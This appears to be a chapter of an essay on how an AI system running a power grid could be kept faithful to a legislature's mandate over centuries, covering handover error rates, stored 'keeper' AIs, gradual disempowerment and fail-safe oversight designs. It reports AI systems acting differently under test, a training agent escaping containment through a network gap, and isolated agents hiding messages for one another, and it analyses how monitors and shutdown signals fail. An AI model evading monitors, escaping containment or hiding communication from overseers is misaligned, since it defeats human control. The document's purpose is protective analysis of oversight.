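An AI reviewer can also be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models separate sound research ideas from unsound ones. With ordinary instructions, the older open model Llama 3.3 accepted every sound proposal but caught only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. With more aggressive instructions, it caught 55.6 per cent but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. The instructions changed how readily the model rejected proposals more than how well it judged them, so whoever wrote the instructions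 would in effect decide how many bad plans were approved.

### A hundred handovers

Each time a new version of the grid system replaces an old one, the people and systems checking it must make sure it still serves the mandate. Suppose they succeed with probability 0.99. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that the mandate survives a hundred handovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the error rate per handover would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

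More frequent new versions make this much harder. Engels and colleagues express the risk as a half-life for control, which is about 69 handovers if the error rate is 1 per cent per handover. The grid system gets a new version every five years, so its half-life would be about 345 years. With a new version every year it would be 69 years, and with one every month less than six. The table shows the consequences for 2267, 240 years after the legislature wrote the mandate.

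| New version every | Handovers by 2267 | Mandate intact, at 1% error | Error rate needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 48 | 62% | 0.22% |
| Year | 240 | 9% | 0.044% |
| Month | 2,880 | practically none | 0.0037% |

An overseer can therefore fail even if its checks stay as good as ever, because a self-improving system must be checked more often. The checks would probably get worse too, since staff would have less time for each one.

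Later correction helps a great deal. Suppose each handover still has a 1 per cent chance of corrupting an intact mandate, but each later handover also has a 10 per cent chance of repairing a corrupted one. Over the long run, the mandate is intact for a share r/(e + r) of the time, where e is the error rate and r the repair rate. Here that share is 0.10/0.11, or about 91 per cent. Without repair, the chance that the mandate is intact drops to 37 per cent after a hundred handovers and keeps falling. A 50 per cent chance of repair raises the long-run share to 98 per cent. Over a hundred handovers, adding a 10 per cent chance of repair does about as much good as making the original checks ten times more accurate.

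But an error can be repaired only if someone notices it. If each version is compared only with the one before it, small changes can pass at every handover and add up to a large one, much as the carpenters at Ise could copy their predecessors' mistakes. The grid office would do better to compare each new version with the founders' examples and the preserved 2027 system as well. Some errors may also be impossible to repair, for example if a new version gains control over the tests for its successors. If one error in ten were permanent, the chance of an intact mandate after a hundred handovers would be a little over 80 per cent instead of 91, and it would keep falling with each further handover.

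Errors that several checkers share are harder to deal with. Suppose one new version in ten has a fault that would corrupt the mandate, and a checker catches 90 per cent of these faults. The error rate is then 1 per cent per handover. Two more equally good checkers, if they fail independently, would reduce it to 0.01 per cent, and the mandate would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a hundred handovers. But if half of the faults each checker misses are ones that all three miss, the error rate is about 0.5 per cent and the chance of survival only about 61 per cent. Adding a hundred more checkers that miss the same faults would hardly improve that chance.

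AI checkers probably share many errors because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A later version of the grid system checking its own successor would be an extreme case. People make different mistakes from AI, so an engineer who catches fewer faults than a fourth AI checker could still add more protection, as long as the engineer reaches a judgement before seeing the AI checkers' verdicts.

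The grid office would also struggle to measure its error rate. As a rough rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without failure. At one handover every five years, that would take 15,000 years. The office would instead have to rehearse handovers on copies of the system, with planted faults, and assume that the copies behaved as the real system would. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, which weakens any evidence from such rehearsals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

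## Whether AI could preserve the mandate itself

Each handover between officials or AI systems risks losing what the founders meant. An overseer could avoid many handovers if its founders taught the mandate to an AI system and stored that system unchanged. The staff of 2267 could then start it and ask what the founders meant by a "reliable" supply.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the general case for this in a 2022 paper, which now appears as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) from the research group Forethought. They assume that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but leave open whether anyone will do so.

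### From a text to a mind

The argument is that an AI system could store much more than a text can record. People still read the Bible, but nobody can ask its authors about a moral problem created by a new technology. An AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and later judge cases that none of them had imagined. In the grid office, such a *keeper* might have worked through ten thousand imaginary blackouts with the people who wrote the mandate.

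The keeper then has to survive unchanged. Copies in many places protect it against fires and earthquakes, while *digital error correction* repairs small faults, such as a single bit that flips from 0 to 1. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a computer resets all the copies to the majority value. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit in a given year is about three in a million with three copies, and about one in 100 million with five. If the office kept 25 copies of a keeper with a trillion two-byte weights, the chance of any wrong bit in a million years would be less than one in a trillion.

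Engineers can get similar protection with much less storage by using more efficient codes. They can also protect calculations by having several computers do each step and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden says that replacing every bit in a civilisation with 25 would be a heavy burden, but doing so for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take few resources.

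Error correction preserves mistakes as well as knowledge, so if the keeper misunderstood the founders in 2027, it would still misunderstand them in the same way in 2267.

A keeper also has to learn, and learning might change its values. It can't judge the nightly power cuts, for example, without knowing about the grid of 2267. Engineers might be able to store an AI system's goals separately from the rest of its thinking, but Finnveden and colleagues don't count on this, because human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's values could be too. They propose that for an important decision, the institution start up a fresh copy of the original keeper, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know.

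Comparing copies could then reveal drift. The institution could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the mandate is influencing them. It could also have an experienced copy summarize its reasoning for a fresh one. If the summary is fair and the fresh copy confidently concludes that the experienced copy has broken a rule it was never supposed to break, the experienced copy has probably drifted.

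### Five keepers and a shared flaw

Random mistakes would remain, and for these Finnveden and colleagues suggest a majority vote. Suppose five keepers each misjudge 10 per cent of hard cases, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong about the same case, which has a probability of

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or less than 1 per cent. Now suppose that the keepers also share a flaw that misleads all five in 5 per cent of cases. The probability of a wrong majority becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or nearly 6 per cent.

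| Keepers voting | Wrong verdicts, independent errors only | With a shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

If the office put one hard case a year to five keepers, it could expect about two wrong verdicts by 2267 without the shared flaw and about fourteen with it. The extra mistakes would also be harder to find. Five fresh copies given the same case would probably correct a random mistake, but they would repeat a shared one every time.

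Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction depends on independent errors, and that larger disruptions break this assumption. Giving the voting copies slightly different backgrounds, as they suggest, would do little about a flaw in the original they were all copied from. The office would do better to have several developers train keepers by different methods. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability for AI agents, mentions that voters could require varied training to prevent "a monoculture of AI goals". Even then, all the keepers would have learned from the same founders and could share the founders' blind spots.

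### Why past regimes fell

A government that disliked the keepers' verdicts could ignore them or switch the keepers off. The last step of the argument is therefore to give the institution overwhelming military and economic power, with loyal AI systems doing every job it depends on. It could store, in many places, everything it needs to rebuild. It could prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for space without permission.

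Finnveden and colleagues calculate that such an institution could afford to have an AI system watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain already cost about $10 an hour. They think stability would require far less surveillance than this.

They also explain why the causes that brought down earlier states might not apply:

| Cause of change | Example | Why it might not recur |
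|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems need not age or die |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions may run out, or may not be enough to help anyone overtake a dominant power |
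| Rebellion | Soldiers joined coups or let them happen | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers |

The second row is less certain than it looks, because Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators didn't age.

This is a good reason not to assume that future institutions will fail as often as past ones did. But most of the table depends on a power that nobody can challenge, which an electricity regulator doesn't have and few people would want it to have. Without that power, a keeper would be much like the Chinese censors, whom the emperor could ignore. It might preserve the founders' meaning and some of their expertise, but people would still have to decide whether to obey it.

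### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and colleagues call two parts of their argument solid: that AI could preserve information, and that a dominant institution could resist disruption. They are less certain that people could give AI the right goals, and that it would keep those goals as it learned. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could do so by ceasing to change.

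The argument assumes that someone has solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues reply that solving an easier version of the problem would be enough. The AI would only have to be as capable as a person, and it would not need to share its makers' values exactly. It could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing AIs. If nobody solves even this version, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so the world still would not carry on as before. That last reply may be correct, but it doesn't help a legislature decide whether it can trust a keeper.

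Keeping the AI at a human level would also be a problem for the grid office. Most of the tests that Finnveden and colleagues describe require testers at least as capable as the system they test. An institution could meet this requirement by never improving its AI, or it could oversee stronger versions through a chain of checkers. The grid system, however, has had forty-eight versions, so a keeper from 2027 might know exactly what the founders wanted and still be unable to follow the latest version's plan. A newer AI could explain the plan, but it would then control what the keeper heard.

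The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed even in an immortal AI. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, companies and nations outlive their members and still change their values. Software is immortal too, he writes, yet it "consistently rots". Resetting the keeper would partly solve this, because a fresh copy can replace one that has changed. But old software usually fails because the machines and data around it have changed, even though the program itself is intact. Resetting the keeper to 2027 would also erase its knowledge of everything that has happened since.

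An institution could go further and shield its AI from any argument that might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues say that, in the extreme case, the institution could halt all progress in philosophy and technology. They include this to show that stability is possible, and hope that few institutions would choose it.

Finally, somebody has to decide what to preserve, and the method would work just as well for terrible values as for good ones. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Better people could also preserve their mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of AI trained in the 1960s, with moral defects that many people at the time would not have recognised.

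Before the 2022 paper, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had called lock-in a weak point in his own essays on the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he thought technology could remove many causes of change, including death. He thought competition between societies was the cause least likely to disappear, since even a government with complete control at home can be attacked from abroad. He could imagine governments locking in whatever they liked, competition favouring the most aggressive and productive, or people deliberately keeping the future open. He considered lock-in a serious possibility but was "far from confident" in his reasoning.

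Some of these doubts matter less over 240 years. Hanson's point that aliens might arrive in about a billion years, for instance, is irrelevant to a power grid. Competition could affect the grid office much sooner. If a neighbouring country gave its AI more freedom and got cheaper electricity, factory owners would soon ask the legislature for the same.

### The right to bind later generations

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defined value lock-in as an event that makes one value system, or set of systems, last for an extremely long time, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. By 2025 MacAskill found the term awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, while in some of the cases that worry him most, powerful people could change course but never will. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by defining lock-in as a drop in uncertainty,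 so a feature of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely than before.

MacAskill describes a constitution enforced by AI to show how lock-in might happen. A dominant government trains an AGI to uphold the constitution and gives it power over police and military robots. The government stores copies of the AGI in several places and regularly starts up the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The two men might settle many arguments about what they had meant, but Madison owned slaves, and few Americans would want to be bound by their answers today.

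The main objection to binding later generations is that they may know more and judge better than the founders did. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, finds the same thought in MacAskill's book, which compares society to molten glass that people should keep from setting. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says he would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether than lock in even open-minded values. An earlier post in the same series, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), disputes his claim that history tends to start out flexible and become rigid later. If the claim is wrong, later generations may find it easier to undo what earlier ones decided.

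Most people would also be glad if some things lasted forever, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in a few institutions to stop someone else from locking in much more. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect open debate this way could end up locking in everyone's values itself. The danger seems smaller if only a few things are locked in and no single body enforces them.

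Unlike the lock-in planners, Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. He wrote to Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Elkins and colleagues found that national constitutions have a median lifespan of 19 years, though the match is a coincidence. Madison answered that the next generation benefits from some of what the present one does, such as borrowing to win independence, and can fairly share the cost. He also feared a struggle each time the laws expired.

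In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea for major new laws and institutions, which would lapse after, say, 20 years unless legislators renewed them. He proposes this especially where people do not yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems. His example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

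However, an expiry date on an overseer's mandate could let opponents abolish the overseer just by delaying the renewal vote. A legislature could instead put the expiry date on the AI system's permission to run the grid. The company would then have a reason to want the vote held on time.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise between permanence and expiry. An institution could resist all change except from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the grid office, the keepers would explain what the founders meant, and the legislature could change the mandate by a public vote. The company, the office and the grid system could not change it themselves. This would prevent accidental drift without giving the founders final say, and it seems the best use of a keeper. But it only works if the people's votes still have an effect.

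### A mandate that nobody can revise

People could lose that ability even if the keepers never made a mistake. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people control them explicitly, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate.

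If AI did most of this work, governments would depend less on their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little by neglecting schools, and one with automated police would have less to fear from protests. Even if no AI system seized power, companies and governments would replace people one decision at a time, because those that refused would fall behind.

The parts of society might also fail to protect one another. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. People would have money, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by relying more on the state, which is under similar pressures.

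Elections could continue while politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards might also remain but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes people keeping formal authority after losing real influence, and it counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence.

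By 2267, the rural district's representatives might still be free to propose a change to the mandate. But the grid system would forecast that the change would be dangerous, AI advisers would draft the bill, and AI companies would pay most of the taxes. The legislature might reject the change every time without anyone breaking a rule. The keepers would correctly report that the mandate's meaning had not changed since 2027.

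### How likely gradual disempowerment is

The case for gradual disempowerment rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because no state has yet replaced most of its people's work with AI. The closest historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Norway is an exception. It stayed democratic as it grew rich from oil, but it had already been a democracy for decades before the discovery. This suggests that countries should secure their citizens' powers before AI income arrives.

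Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are about other dangers. People would still own companies and land after their wages disappeared, and their AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own incomes, governments could tax them. Davidson considers it a serious danger that a few people might end up with nearly all the wealth and power, but he does not see why they would give it up when truthful AI could warn them of the consequences. He guesses that, if people solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

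The difference may not matter much to people in the rural district, since they can't change the mandate themselves and are no better off just because a few shareholders in the capital can.

An institution can also keep its formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. The example is limited because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's armies fought Charles I for years before he was executed in 1649.

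In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this kind of conflict. They describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but he argues that people would push back as they notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. He therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or change suddenly. He may well be right about the next few decades. Resistance is less certain after that, because it has often depended on strikes, boycotts and soldiers refusing orders, all of which AI would weaken.

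Davidson also thinks society could respond to gradual problems as they appear, with help from AI. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin that this might not be enough, because ordinary competition could push people towards results that none of them wanted, even if each had a perfectly loyal AI system. A grid company with a loyal AI would still lose business if it kept slow human checks that its rivals had dropped.

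Other critics question whether losing control would be so bad. Davidson says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Forethought's newsletter suggests that the benefits of a handover could outweigh the harm of taking decisions away from people, whose values will change greatly in any case.

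These arguments are more convincing for decisions that people can reverse. A legislature might sensibly let AI set electricity prices for a decade and then judge the results. If it also gave up the power to reverse that decision, it would be relying on the AI having been aligned correctly the first time, with no safe way to discover a mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to avoid them as they become more costly. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, including how much democratic procedures affect outcomes.

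The grid office could take part in such a measurement. Once a generation, the law could require the legislature to put a real choice about the mandate to a public vote, such as how to share power cuts in a shortage. The office would then check whether the grid system's behavior had changed. If people voted to end the nightly cuts and the district was still losing power at night a year later, the office would know that the vote no longer controlled the system, however well the keepers remembered 2027.

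## Designing AI so that less depends on permanent oversight

The grid office can learn from a public vote that people have lost control of the system, but by then it may lack the money, skill or authority to restore that control. Founders could prepare for this by designing the system to do limited harm even if its overseers fail. People who manage nuclear waste have argued for decades about how far to rely on such designs.

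### Burying waste or looking after it

*Passive safety* comes from a system's design and does not depend on anyone watching the system. Engineers aim for it in geological disposal, where they seal nuclear waste deep underground in stable rock. Even so, the Nuclear Energy Agency wants people to keep watching these sites for as long as they can.

The best argument for burying nuclear waste is that the waste will outlast any institution. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. It also seems unfair for people who used the electricity to leave their descendants the endless job of looking after the waste, and EU law requires governments to avoid placing undue burdens on future generations.

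Supporters of *rolling stewardship* would instead keep the waste where people can reach it and have each generation deliberately hand responsibility to the next. *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Mraz, 2018) traces the idea to a 1995 report by the US National Research Council. A Canadian campaign group later applied it to nuclear waste. Every twenty years until someone found a permanent solution, an organisation independent of the waste producers would inspect the containers, repackage the waste if necessary and rewrite the instructions.

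The case for stewardship is that nobody can test a repository for 100,000 years, and a leak is easier to repair if people can reach it. Germany put about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste in Asse, a former salt mine, between 1967 and 1978. Water has been seeping into the mine for decades, and in 2013 the German parliament ordered the drums removed, a job that will take decades and cost billions of euros.

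Stewardship assumes that each generation of an institution can hand the work to the next. If each twenty-year handover succeeds with probability 0.99, the chain has an 86 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. A break need not be a disaster if people resume the work before the waste containers fail. But even Mraz, who favours stewardship, considers it unsafe to leave waste in today's interim stores for a century or more, and doubts that present states will last as long as the waste.

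Burial requires less of institutions, but they still have to build the repository properly. In 2014 a drum burst in a New Mexico repository because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, and the site stopped taking waste for almost three years. Burial also depends on later generations not digging into the waste by accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency used past drilling near the New Mexico site to predict 67 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. At more recent drilling rates, the figure would be 148.

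Some countries combine safe design with continued oversight. French law requires that buried nuclear waste remain retrievable for at least a century. The repository is designed to stay safe if institutions fail, but while they last, they can correct flaws in the design. This looks like the better model for AI, since nobody yet knows how to build a powerful AI system that is safe without supervision.

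AI is harder to contain than waste because it might act to get around a barrier. But it needs electricity and working chips, so it stops if people stop supplying them. Designers can build on this by making AI systems stop by default, as railway engineers did with trains in the nineteenth century. George Westinghouse's automatic brake used air pressure to hold the brakes off, so a burst hose stopped the train.

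### Permissions that expire

The legislature could let the AI system run the grid for ten years at a time. Substations would obey only commands that carried a current digital key, and a court would issue a new key after each vote to renew. If the key expired, the substations would ignore the AI and follow simple preset rules. The office would have to inspect the substations to make sure the company had not removed the key check.

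For more than three centuries, the British army's discipline has depended on laws that expire unless Parliament renews them. Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act in 1689 and made it temporary so that no king could keep a disciplined army without Parliament's renewed consent. It now passes a new act every five years and approves its continuation in the years between. A renewal requirement can therefore last longer than almost any office, but these renewals have become routine. Members of Parliament could hardly refuse, because the army would lose the legal basis for its discipline.

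Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, Parliament passed a "temporary" anti-terrorism law within days. It kept renewing or re-enacting the law until 2000, when it passed a permanent replacement.

In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It later made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two. Most Americans did not know the government was using one of these powers to collect their phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave Congress an occasion to act, but it made little difference until the public knew how the government was using the powers.

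An expiry date also achieves nothing if the activity continues after it. The Congressional Budget Office found that Congress provided about $516 billion for 2024 to activities whose authorisations had expired.

Texas has a more serious system. Since 1977, most of its agencies have had to close unless the legislature renews them, usually every twelve years, and a commission with its own staff reviews each agency first. Lawmakers have abolished about forty agencies and merged or transferred the work of about fifty more. But the deadlines also give politicians leverage. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to keep the state's medical licensing board open because he wanted a special session on other issues. The legislature had to return that summer to save the board.

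Renewing the grid system's permission would probably become as routine as renewing the army's. The company and its AI would supply most of the evidence, and few legislators would vote for a blackout. To give legislators a real choice, the law could require the company to prove before each vote that the country could manage without the system. An independent body could check the evidence, as in Texas.

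Permissions can also expire by accident. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software left millions of customers of the British network O2 without mobile data for most of a day.

### Systems that stop when oversight lapses

A system can also be designed to run only while its overseers keep sending a signal. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must hold down, so that the train brakes if the driver collapses. The grid system could run only while the office confirmed each week that it had reviewed the logs. The device that checked for this confirmation would have to be outside the AI's control, and someone other than the company would have to maintain it.

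In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. Releasing his pedal would have applied the brakes, but the weight of his legs probably held it in place. The train left the track on a bend, and seven people died. An office could likewise keep sending its weekly signal long after its staff had stopped understanding the logs. It would be safer to accept the signal only if the staff had recently found a planted fault.

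OpenAI has built a system for halting its own research jobs that also stops them by default. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system, which has the same name, tracks every research job that uses a model. When someone decides to stop a job, Control Room marks it as ended, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. That software also refuses requests if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The model's output can take up to 35 seconds to stop because computers briefly store earlier permissions instead of checking each one afresh.

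An incident on 20 September 2026 showed why such a system was necessary. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, training on a search task without internet access, found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for about two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand.

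OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the gap in two independent layers and abandoned the training run involved. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and the company's strongest models continually look for ways out. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research still found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in late October.

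The 35 seconds cover only the last step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they are expected to pause the work. Unless the monitoring system stops the job automatically, a halt could therefore take about an hour, during which an AI system running a power grid could do a great deal of damage. Control Room is for OpenAI's own staff, so it would not help an outside overseer whose order the company rejected.

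### Why stopping gets harder

OpenAI's September pause in training frontier models hardly affected the public because ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company lost research time, but no hospital or power station had to find a replacement for OpenAI's models.

A model becomes harder to stop as more people use it. OpenAI keeps models isolated during research, but once employees use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. As use widens, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour, along with filters and monitoring (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). Once the public depends on a model, its developer can't isolate it without removing what makes it useful.

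Overseers can come to depend on AI too. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. An order to halt every model would then also halt the ones looking for intruders. The grid office would need at least some monitoring that works without AI.

### Limits on memory and self-modification

An AI system that forgets regularly would find it harder to pursue a hidden plan for years. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) warned that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they persist. The company paused access to one such model after seeing failures during limited internal use that its earlier tests had not covered. It restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

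For the grid system, engineers could erase the working memory every month and store the weights where the system could not change them. A new version would run only after both the office and a court had approved it. These limits would mean little if the company held the only keys to the storage and the chips, because whoever controlled them would have to enforce the limits.

A system can also keep memories in places that nobody considers memory. 日本時事新聞 reports that in OpenAI's July incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated left messages for one another in a shared service for software components. The grid system could leave notes for itself in maintenance schedules. Banning the system from changing its own weights would also achieve little if it still did most of the design work on its successor and people approved whatever it proposed.

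A grid system might repeat the mistakes it made in last winter's storm if a reset erases its memory of them. Engineers could keep a record of such events and decide which lessons to restore after each reset. This would be slow, but it would give them a regular reason to study what the system had learned.

### Keeping services able to run without the AI

An overseer can stop a system without serious harm only if people can manage without it. In December 2015, hackers took control of parts of Ukraine's electricity network and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

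A legislature could require the grid company to keep such controls, train enough crews, and run each region without the AI for one week a year. The office would choose the week, because the company would prefer one with mild weather. This protection would probably weaken gradually. The company might install equipment that no human crew could coordinate, or persuade the office to accept a simulation instead of a real week. The company should therefore have to pass this weeklong test before installing a new version of the AI, while the old one is still available.

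### What the limits would cost

These measures would make AI less useful. The country would pay for crews who seldom work, and it would sometimes use a slower system than the best one available. Suppose that a manual fallback costs £200 million a year and would reduce the damage from losing the AI by £40 billion. The fallback then pays for itself if the chance of losing the AI is above 0.5 per cent a year. A budget committee would see the cost every year but might never see the fallback prevent any damage, so it would be tempted to cut the fallback after a few decades without a failure.

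A company that accepts limits may also fall behind a competitor that doesn't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a rival with the same chips and no monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, when OpenAI announced its two-week pause in August, Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need one. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but each company was deciding for itself how much caution was enough.

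Companies could agree to slow down together. Sam Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals may find it hard to agree. TechSpot reports that public calls for a slowdown by Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Governments could impose the same limits on everyone, but they compete too. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. A national grid is easier to protect from competitive pressure than an AI developer, since a legislature can bind every company that wants to run the grid.

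A shutdown can also do harm when it happens by mistake or at the wrong moment. At Fukushima in 2011, Reactor 1 had a cooling system that worked without pumps. Engineers had designed its valves to close if the control circuits lost power, in case a pipe had broken. When the tsunami cut the power, the valves closed, or nearly closed, just as the reactor needed cooling. None of the operators on duty had used the system before, and they were slow to realise it had stopped. The designers' safe default was wrong for that emergency, and the operators had too little experience to correct it.

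Designers can reduce false stops by making several monitors vote. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, catches 90 per cent of real emergencies, and errs independently of the others.

| Rule for stopping the system | Average time between false stops | Real emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 2.7 years | 90% |
| Either of two | 1.4 years | 99% |
| Both of two | 2,700 years | 81% |
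| Any two of three | 900 years | 97% |

Many nuclear reactors use rules like the last one. A common-cause failure, such as a severe storm causing errors in all three monitors, would make the real figures worse. At least one monitor should therefore rely on simple measurements of voltage and frequency instead of AI.

The office could also stop the AI in one region at a time, switching that region to manual control while the AI runs the others, so that a mistaken order would do less damage. It could begin with the rural district, where people already lose power every night. If a human crew kept the power on there for a week without straining the national supply, the company would have to explain why the AI could not.
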